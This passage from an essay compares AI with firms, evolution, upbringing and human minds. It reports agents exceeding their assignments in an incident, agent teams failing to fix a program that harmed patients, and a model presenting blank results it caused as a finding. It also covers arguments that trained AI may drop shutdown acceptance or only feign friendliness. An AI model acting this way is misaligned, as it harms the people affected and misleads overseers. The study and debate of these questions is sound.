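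No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which gives an average of at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers ran each setup about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Evidently, a developer can't tell how safely a team of copies will behave from how safely the model behaves alone or on a different task.

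The researchers then had another model read the logs of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. When the researchers adjusted for which model the agents used, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. When they also adjusted for these three behaviors, the gap fell to 3.9 points, so the behaviors account for 84% of the original gap.

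This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, with some reservations. The model that labeled the logs had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The same behaviors explained the gap much less well on the news task, and all the models came from Anthropic.

The agents are also only partly like Darley and Latané's bystanders. A bystander has no assigned part in the emergency, but each programmer agent was told to build one piece of the program, so agents that kept to their own piece may simply have been obeying instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that agents that ignore the limits of their task can be dangerous too. In the July incident, for example, agents caused trouble by going far beyond what anyone had asked of them. Teams of agents can therefore fail by taking too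 little initiative or too much, and a developer who fixes one problem could make the other worse.

The comparison with firms was more useful for finding remedies. Neither peer review between agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. An ethics lead also helped in separate tasks where teams wrote consulting proposals, at least with Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on those tasks.

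Limiting the size of a team may not be enough. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) wants to outlaw large swarms to make human supervision possible, because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. The teams that wrote the sepsis and news programs had only nine agents, but no human was supervising them, and their small size alone gave no protection.

### Agents that work for different people

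Members of a firm work for the same employer, but Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each served a different user while sharing a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a team of these agents with a single coordinator that acted for everyone. The teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting.

With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator and 7% for teams that couldn't communicate. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen members, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

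More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them, perhaps because teams without messages could still read shared notes about the patients. Sometimes the facts about a patient's condition came in over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book these patients in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases.

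The fixes that worked also varied. With the computing budget, adding a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first helped so much that teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator. In a setting where agents placed group orders, letting only a leader check out made almost no difference. Agents often completed an order before a message about someone's request had reached them. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

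A human manager would recognize most of this, but the coordinator has no real counterpart in a firm. It receives every user's request in full and works on all of them at once, which no manager of sixteen people could do. Companies need many employees partly because one person can know and do only so much, and that reason applies less to AI.

These results count against Clark's assumption that AI systems already coordinate better than people. They don't show that AI systems are worse, because neither study included human teams. OpenAI had also trained the model in the July incident specifically to collaborate, so its agents may have been better at it than the agents in these experiments. A team can also work well but be less safe than a single agent. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier work by Shen and others in which simulated firms of AI agents got more done than single agents but behaved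 less ethically.

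## Trying rival comparisons: evolution, upbringing and reading

People who read about the same OpenAI agents compared them to a civilization, a tribe and a swarm. When a speaker offers only one comparison, it's easy to forget that others were available. A good way to test a comparison is to look for a rival, another source that fits the target about as well but leads to the opposite conclusion. If a rival exists, the features that both sources share with the target can't support either conclusion, so the speaker has to say what does.

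Matthew Barnett put this challenge to Ajeya Cotra in 2024. In a podcast interview, Cotra had compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but as an adult it could "tear off your face", however well you raised it. Barnett asked why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. A retriever puppy is also charming, isn't human and grows much stronger, but it usually becomes a gentle adult. He thought it plausible that she left out the retriever because it would have undermined her case.

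Barnett accepted that the chimpanzee is enough to illustrate that a well-raised AI *could* turn out dangerous, and that no number of friendly dogs refutes this. He objected to using the chimpanzee to suggest that this outcome is likely.

### Replies in defense of the chimpanzee

One reply was that Cotra's chimpanzee comparison helps correct people who think of AI as a child and assume that kind treatment will make it good, because upbringing works differently on different learners. In a famous case, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son in 1931 and treated the two as similarly as they could. After nine months Gua had not learned to speak, while the boy had begun to imitate her food calls. This supports the reply, but it also shows a difference between chimpanzees and language models, which learn human language extremely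 well.

Another critic said that the retriever is the more cherry-picked example, because people have domesticated very few of the world's species, and each took a long time. Barnett answered that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behavior, whereas AI training does select for it. This exchange was more useful than either comparison alone because it identified a relevant difference, which is that people have bred retrievers but not chimpanzees for how they behave toward humans. The next step is to ask how well AI training selects for such behavior.

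A third reply was that we may all die if we wrongly expect AI to be safe, whereas we lose time and some benefits if we wrongly expect it to be dangerous. This difference in stakes can justify precautions even when the danger is improbable, but it isn't a reason to think that AI resembles a chimpanzee more than a dog.

Critics also accused Barnett of doing what he complained about. He had written that AI systems will be "born directly into our society", which makes readers think of children. He answered that he had labeled the passage as a picture and not an argument. That is a fair defense, though readers may well remember the picture without the label. One commenter suggested that anyone offering a comparison should also present a plausible rival and explain why their own is better.

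### Soares on evolution and contraception

The rule is easiest to try on a comparison that its defenders have worked out in detail, such as the one between AI training and human evolution. Nate Soares made this comparison in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. Natural selection favored our ancestors by a single measure, inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. They didn't pursue fitness itself. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which served fitness well enough in their surroundings. Humans later came to understand fitness and could have made it their goal, but they invented condoms instead, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

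Soares expects something similar from AI. Suppose a company trains a system in many simulated games, the system learns to let designated characters switch it off, and the company concludes that it accepts being shut down. Soares thinks the system may have learned only habits that happened to score well in those games. Once it becomes capable enough to act in very different situations, he expects it to keep its skills but lose those habits.

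He also uses evolution to argue that we should expect AI abilities to extend suddenly, which he calls the "sharp left turn". His evidence is that humans quickly outdid every other animal on measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. Either of his two claims could be true without the other, since an AI system's abilities might leap ahead while its good behavior survived, or its behavior might get worse without any leap.

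The facts about human evolution are less tidy than the comparison suggests. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. Cannell also considers humans a great evolutionary success, and by numbers he is right, since there are over eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Yet people who understand genetics still choose to have few children or none. Humans are therefore an example of a learner that failed to adopt the measure that shaped it, but they don't yet show that this has led to failure by that measure.

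### Pope's rival: learning within a lifetime

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) objects that contraception is not a case of a trained system changing its behavior in a new environment. The brain of a modern woman who takes the pill has been learning from modern surroundings since birth. She didn't grow up among Stone Age hunters and then move to a city. She and her distant ancestor are like two separate training runs on different data, so it's no surprise that they behave differently.

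Evolution also shapes behavior only indirectly. It changes genes, the genes build a brain that finds certain things rewarding, and the brain learns from experience. AI developers usually adjust the network itself, much as experience adjusts a brain. Pope concludes that we can learn more about AI from how people learn within their lifetimes than from evolution.

| | Evolution | Childhood learning | Model training |
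|---|---|---|---|
| What is adjusted | Genes, which then guide the growth of a brain | Connections between brain cells | Weights in a neural network |
| By what signal | Which individuals leave more descendants | Feelings such as pleasure and pain, and errors in predicting what the senses will report | Errors in predicting text, then scores for the model's outputs |
| Over what period | Thousands of generations | About 20 years, and to some extent for life | Usually weeks or months |
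| Who chooses the signal | Nobody | Genes fix much of what feels rewarding, while parents and others choose many of the experiences | The developer, within the limits of what it can measure |

The first two rows support Pope's view. The last row supports neither comparison, because a developer can quickly rewrite the scoring rule, but no parent can decide what a child's brain will find rewarding.

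Pope also has an explanation for the speed of human progress. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes one step. Other animals lose nearly all of that learning when they die, but human culture keeps some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so he sees no similar speedup to gain from keeping more of it. He does think AI progress could accelerate sharply if AI systems took over AI research, but through a different mechanism that people can study directly.

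To explain why the mechanism matters, Pope imagines a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers needn't conclude from this that cars in general tend to explode. The reasoning is sound, but applying it to evolution requires knowing why evolution's results diverged from what it selected for, and Soares and Pope disagree about that.

Their disagreement can be put in terms of probability. Let G be the claim that learners in general tend to abandon the aim behind their training once they become capable, and let E be the fact that humans use contraception. Learning E multiplies the odds of G by

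P(E|G) / P(E|not G)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that P(E|G) is 0.9. If E would be surprising without a general tendency, so that P(E|not G) is 0.1, the odds of G rise ninefold, and someone who gave G a 50% chance should raise that to 90%. But if evolution's indirect way of shaping behavior would probably have led to contraception anyway, P(E|not G) might be 0.8, and the same person should raise it only to about 53%. Pope can therefore make Soares's evidence nearly worthless, without denying any fact about humans, by showing that those facts were to be expected either way.

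### The best reply to Pope

A defender of Soares can grant that lifetime learning is the closer match and ask why it usually works out well in humans. Evolution has given children a strong interest in other people and a capacity to feel for them, and parents and teachers build on both. If an AI system lacks such a starting point, a good upbringing may do much less for it, as with Gua, the chimpanzee the Kelloggs raised in their home.

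Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that evolution is very different from gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, which is too little to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. Our ancestors had to look like good friends to survive, and the simplest way for evolution to produce people who did was to produce people who really were good friends, at least some of the time. Gradient descent can adjust billions or trillions of weights with every batch of text, so a model has room to store a vast number of ways to sound friendly without having to be friendly. They add that a model can learn to predict what drunk people will say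 without getting drunk, and may likewise learn to predict kind people without becoming kind.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, start from the same difference but draw the opposite conclusion. Because gradient descent controls every weight, they expect a model's behavior to follow its training data much more closely than an animal's behavior follows its genes. They compare training to upbringing instead, and write that if you raise a person in a culture that regards lending at interest as immoral, you can predict with high reliability that the person will agree.

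Barnett's question to Cotra also applies to this example. Why choose moneylending rather than a devout family whose children leave the faith? Moneylending is also a mixed case. The medieval Church condemned interest, and many merchants presumably agreed, but some of them hid interest in currency deals in which the borrower repaid in another currency at a favorable rate. They followed the wording of the rule while evading its purpose, and people worry that AI might do the same. Barnett and colleagues do better than Cotra in one respect, because they name a mechanism that others can examine, the direct adjustment of the network that determines behavior.

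The two sides disagree about whether precise control produces the trait a developer wants or only a close match to the rewarded behavior. Facts about genomes can't settle this, and although observations of AI models might, the sides also disagree about which observations would count as evidence. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations absent from its training data, and rarely catch it plotting against them. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not be much evidence, because he expects the failure to come only with greater abilities. His view is consistent but hard to test before the danger arrives.

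Both sources suggest that a trained system won't simply adopt its training signal as its aim, and this holds whichever comparison we choose. A person's brain learns partly from pleasure, but most people would refuse a lifetime of pleasure if it meant the death of someone they love. They don't treat the signal that trained them as their goal, just as they don't treat genetic fitness as their goal. The sources disagree about how far a system's aims will depart from what its trainer intended, and whether anyone can predict the direction.

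### Breeding as a third source

In animal breeding, unlike in either of these comparisons, somebody chooses the signal on purpose. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano prefers breeding to natural selection as a comparison for that reason. He thinks that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits, at least across the present range of human ability. He thinks careful breeding would plausibly fail eventually, but at a level far beyond current human abilities. Breeding also gives a better argument for the golden retriever comparison, since people produced dogs by selecting animals that got along with them.

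Breeders, however, can select only for what they notice. Natural selection has a similar limit. Tigers look bright orange to people, but deer can't easily tell orange from green, so hunting deer put little pressure on tigers to be any other color. In the same way, a developer who tests for some kinds of bad behavior may leave others untouched without knowing which. Breeders have also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, because they wanted flat faces and accepted or overlooked the side effects.

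Unlike a breeder, an AI developer doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation and can write down what it wants in words the model can interpret. But a breeder has the advantage of starting with an animal whose ancestors people have lived with for thousands of years. Soares grants that humans have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee problems and change the training. The breeding comparison emphasizes this difference, so it supports a more hopeful forecast than his, though a much less confident one than "dogs turned out fine".

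### Hinton's tiger cub and his mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton has used upbringing to support both a warning and a hope. In April 2025, he compared AI to a tiger cub that people are raising and that will outgrow them. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that August, he made AI the parent in the comparison. He said the only model we have of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", and he urged developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI.

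| | Tiger cub | Mother and baby |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | The young animal | The parent |
| People's role | The keeper | The child |
| What decides the outcome | The tiger's inborn drives | The mother's inborn drives |
| What people should do | Make sure it won't want to kill them | Make sure it wants to care for them |

The two comparisons point in opposite directions, but in both, what the stronger party wants matters more than how the weaker party handles it. Someone could accept both, taking the tiger as what we may get by default and the mother as what we should try to build. They conflict only if a speaker uses one as a forecast and ignores the other.

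The mother comparison proves less than Hinton's phrase suggests. A baby's cry can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and which of its wishes to ignore. She protects its interests, but it doesn't otherwise control her. Mammals that neglected their young left fewer descendants, so evolution produced brains and hormones that make most mothers respond to their babies. Even so, animal mothers sometimes abandon their young, for example when food is short. AI lacks this evolutionary history, and Hinton acknowledged that he didn't know how to give it a maternal instinct. Most children also grow up and take charge of their own lives, but humanity might never outgrow an AI mother.

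The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection applies even if developers could build the instinct into AI, because people may not want AI to act as their parent.

The dog can also stand for either AI or humans. Barnett's retriever stood for AI, and the comparison was reassuring because the dog was gentle and people were in charge. Mati Simm's column for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, *Kas tehisintellekt on kratt, tiigrikutsikas või deemon?* ("Is AI a kratt, a tiger cub or a demon?"), puts humans in the dog's place to show how they could lose control, even to an affectionate owner. Simm suggests that a superintelligence might treat humanity as he treats his own dog, a much-loved member of the family whose welfare depends on its owners. He doesn't ask the dog's permission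 or discuss his goals in life with it.

Simm also considers the kratt, a creature of Estonian folklore that fetches goods for its master and turns nasty if he fails to feed it. Estonians also use the word to mean AI. Simm thinks the kratt suits narrow systems but is too stupid to represent anything smarter than people. He prefers the daemons of ancient Greece, unpredictable spirits that could bring either blessings or ruin. That comparison avoids favoring one outcome, but it can't be used to predict what AI will do, because a daemon could do anything.

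### Schoolchildren in two copyright rulings

Courts can't leave rival comparisons unresolved, because they have to decide the case. In June 2025, two federal judges in the same California district ruled two days apart on whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted books without permission. Both considered a comparison between training a model and people learning to write by reading, and they disagreed about it.

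The companies relied on fair use, a doctrine in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier used, and the effect on its market. The first factor favors the copier if the use is "transformative", meaning it adds something new or serves a different purpose.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training was highly transformative. He compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer, and called it unthinkable to make people pay each time they recall a book or draw on it in writing something new. The authors who sued argued that training would lead to an explosion of works competing with theirs. Alsup answered that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, copyright law exists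 to encourage original works and doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. The authors had not claimed that the model gave users copies of their books.

Judge Vince Chhabria responded to this directly in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He too found the training highly transformative. But he wrote that, in terms of market effects, using books to teach children to write is "not remotely like" using them to build a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He called the analogy inapt and said it was no reason to dismiss market effects, which he regarded as the most important factor.

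Whether the comparison holds depends on which factor a judge is considering. The first factor concerns what the copier does with the books. A child and a model both use existing texts to learn to produce different ones. The number of texts they produce afterward matters little under this factor, but it matters a great deal under the fourth, which concerns sales. A child takes years to become a writer and may then finish a book every year or two, which is too little for any publisher to notice, while a model can produce text for millions of users at once.

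The judges disagreed about whether the law counts the harm that Chhabria called market dilution, in which a flood of new works reduces sales of the old ones without copying them. They didn't disagree about how fast AI can write. Alsup's comparison stands if the law ignores that harm, because a model's speed is then irrelevant to the case. If the law counts it, speed is the most relevant difference between a model and a human writer. More facts about neural networks wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about what copyright is for.

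The outcomes show that a comparison may have little effect on its own. Chhabria rejected the one that favored AI companies but still ruled for Meta on training, because the thirteen authors who sued had presented no meaningful evidence of dilution. He stressed that the ruling covered only those authors. Alsup accepted the comparison, yet Anthropic ended up paying far more than Meta. Comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write didn't address how the company got its books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million from pirate sites to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that fair use didn't excuse this.

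Anthropic then agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, and the court gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Because of the settlement, no higher court would review Alsup's comparison in that case. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them, but that claim doesn't depend on whether training resembles reading.

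The US Copyright Office had rejected a broader version of the comparison in a draft report in May 2025. It observed that fair use doesn't excuse everything people do to learn, since a student isn't allowed to copy all the books in a library for her own education. This is a good objection to the argument that training must be legal because it is like learning. It challenges the companies' assumption about what humans may do, so it would apply even if models learned exactly as people do.

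In two European rulings in November 2025, the courts had to decide another comparison, whether a model's weights are more like a person's memory or a computer disk. A singer doesn't infringe copyright merely by remembering a song, but a company may do so by keeping it on a disk. Whether a model learns as a child does or competes with authors hardly matters to this question. A Munich court decided that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of German songs and that holding them in the weights counted as reproduction. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because the model didn't store the pictures it had learned from. The laws and the evidence differed, so the rulings don't flatly contradict each other.

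## Finding where the comparison with a human mind stops holding

An employer who hires someone with a top mark in a hard mathematics exam can reasonably expect that person to be able to plan a small study, follow a page of instructions and notice when a result makes no sense. The exam did not test these abilities, but among people they tend to go together with skill at mathematics. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and researchers have since found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests.

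The pattern is weaker than many people assume. Let *r* be the correlation between a test and performance in a job. Someone who scores *z* standard deviations above average on the test will typically perform about

*r* × *z*

standard deviations above average in the job. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, put *r* at about 0.31 for tests of general mental ability, well below an older estimate of 0.51. An applicant who beats 98% of test takers is about two standard deviations above average. With *r* at 0.31, we should expect job performance 0.62 standard deviations above average, which beats roughly 73% of workers.

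That correlation was observed in people and may not hold for language models. People use the same memory, concentration and schooling in exams and at the office, which probably explains much of the correlation. A model gets its skills from training, and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. A model could therefore become superb at exam problems while improving much less at work that no program can score.

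Abilities go together across models to some extent. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a single factor accounts for most of the differences between models' scores on standard benchmarks, the sets of problems researchers use to compare models. So a model that beats another on one benchmark will probably beat it on the next. But we can't infer from this whether a model that scores as well as a mathematician can do the rest of a mathematician's job.

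### Exam results and office work

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which released a revised version in June 2026 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, when it launched in September.

In October, Epoch tried the same model and five others on Epoch's own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and study design. It got about the same background information as a new hire, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

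Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier requirements, so 65% doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way there. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back every time if an employee had submitted it.

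In November, Hong (2026) found a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models, including two newer ones. None met the staff standard, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure that Epoch fits to scores from 59 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*).

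| Model | Benchmark result | Share of Epoch's staff standard met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% on the revised FrontierMath Tier 4 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About level with GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's index | 82% |

A great mathematician might also design an ugly chart, so failing at graphic design doesn't separate AI from people. One of GPT-6 Astra's other mistakes is better evidence of a difference. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. A person who can solve research-level mathematics would very likely have asked why so many answers were missing.

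*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents made comparable mistakes. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' human authors rejected both results. The agents' own automated reviews had already found many of the faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They stopped with more than half of one budget unspent.

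Epoch's figures come from a few tasks at one organization, and the choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse. Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. The gap between exams and work can also narrow quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional, rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A claim about where the comparison with a human expert stops holding should therefore include a date and the model's name.

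Even "AI research" is too broad a category for predicting whether an AI agent will succeed at a task. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write software for running finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A gap that wide would be surprising in a single human engineer.

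### Whether a fluent answer signals knowledge

Someone who talks easily and precisely about heart valves has usually studied medicine, because people rarely learn to talk that way without learning the subject. Philosophers have also treated language as evidence of thought. René Descartes held that arranging words sensibly in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine could do it. Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

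Language models can now write sensibly about almost anything, which weakens the link between sensible writing and a human-like mind. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a human-like mind in text on too little evidence, much as people see faces in clouds. They don't claim that every such impression is wrong.

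We can test whether fluent answers signal knowledge more easily than whether they signal a mind. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

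Let *k* be the share of questions a model answers correctly and *g* its hallucination rate. Of the answers it gives, the share that are right is

*k* / (*k* + *g*(1 − *k*))

Suppose, for illustration, that two models both answer half of the questions correctly. If *g* is 59% for the first and 4% for the second, about 63% of the first model's answers are right, compared with about 96% of the second's. Both models know the same amount and may write well, but a reader should trust the second far more. Real models also differ in *k*, and Artificial Analysis didn't run them all at the same effort setting, so readers can't tell from the published rates alone which model's answers are most reliable.

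Comparing language models with people helps explain why the models guess, but it is less helpful for explaining why their guesses sound fluent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores reward guessing. Students guess for the same reason when an exam has no penalty for wrong answers. But an examiner can often spot a bluffing student by their hesitation or vagueness, while a model may give no such sign.

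### One foolish mistake

Critics of AI also go wrong when they expect it to follow the human pattern. When chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry" in 2024, some people wrongly took it as proof that the systems couldn't reason. An adult who couldn't count them would probably struggle with most office work, but a language model doesn't receive a word as a row of letters. Software first cuts the text into chunks, often several letters long, and gives the model a number for each chunk, so the model has to know the spelling from its training.

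In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this kind of profile "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of typical humans. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single field. So one bizarre failure doesn't show that an AI system generally lacks ability, and a high IQ score doesn't show that it has broad ability, even though such scores may predict other abilities in humans.

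Like Stuart Russell, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence. They argue that any overall score depends on arbitrary choices about what to count and how to weight it. The two best-known indexes support their argument. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights knowledge work, coding, science and a general category equally, while Epoch fits a statistical model to its 59 benchmarks. The commentator Zvi noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but trailed it by three points on the Artificial Analysis index.

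This is less of a problem for an employer, who knows what a particular job requires and can weight the tasks accordingly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel may also be too confident that humans will keep some advantages, since an intelligence could be very strange and still outdo people at everything. In February 2026 they gave manual dexterity as an example of what AI systems struggle with. By November, according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic was showing robots controlled by Fable 5.2 unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube.

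Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of a misleading mistake comes from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a neural network that had labeled it correctly now gives it an absurd label. Critics concluded that such networks had never learned what the objects were. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered pictures so that a network mistook them for something else, gave each one the network's wrong label, and trained a new network on those pictures alone. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network recognized unaltered pictures far better than chance, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that humans fall for optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence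 that we lack general intelligence.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies a distinction from linguistics to such errors. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they do on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the language. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Firestone argues that we can't infer a difference in competence from a difference in performance unless both sides worked under similar constraints. For instance, a person can call a strange image "a sort of wavy pattern", whereas a network may have to choose from a fixed list of labels. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice, and the participants picked the network's odd label much more often than chance.

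Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024). They describe two ways of underrating a model by treating humans as the standard. One is to overlook something about the test that keeps the model from showing an ability it has. For example, in an early comparison, language models did worse than people at sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received training for the task. Andrew Lampinen found that a model outperformed the people once he gave it a short prompt with some examples.

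The other bias is to dismiss a successful method because humans don't use it. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, and worked out its method. The network used sines and cosines, in effect turning the numbers into rotations. Schoolchildren don't add this way, but the method gives correct answers on sums the network never saw in training.

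Defenders of AI could abuse these distinctions by blaming every failure on the test. Such an excuse is credible only if the model succeeds once the obstacle is removed. If a model counts the r's correctly when someone puts spaces between the letters, the chunks probably caused the failure. If it still fails after testers have removed every obstacle they can think of, it most likely lacks the ability.

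GPT-6 Astra confused performance with competence in this same way in Epoch's pilot experiment, when it attributed to the models a limit it had set itself. Epoch's own test also limited the models, since they had to work without help, whereas a new hire would have asked a colleague what a good chart looks like. The scores therefore show how well the models work alone, which is what matters for replacing staff, but they may understate what the models could do with some feedback.

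### Clever Hans and the signing apes

A good performance can mislead as badly as a poor one. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and a commission that investigated in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong when the questioner didn't. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst discovered that questioners unknowingly tensed slightly as Hans tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number.

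Hans was impressively good at reading tiny human movements. His audience saw him give correct answers and assumed he had calculated them as a person would. Pfungst exposed the mistake by finding conditions in which calculating would lead to a different answer from watching the questioner.

People who test AI can do the same. A model may get an exam question right because it saw the solution in training or because the user's wording gives the answer away. Epoch faced this problem with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that is nearly a decade old and has been discussed at length online. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the lowest difficulty. To check how much this depended on prior knowledge of the game, the researchers also had models play the sequel, released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting and 17% at the original's.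 The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the model clearly wasn't relying only on what it had read about the first game.

Researchers who taught sign language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s had a harder time ruling out such explanations. They reported striking moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would learn to form sentences. Terrace and colleagues studied videotapes of the sessions and concluded in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979) that Nim mostly signed after a teacher prompted him and often copied the teacher's signs. Nim's longer strings of signs were mostly repetition.

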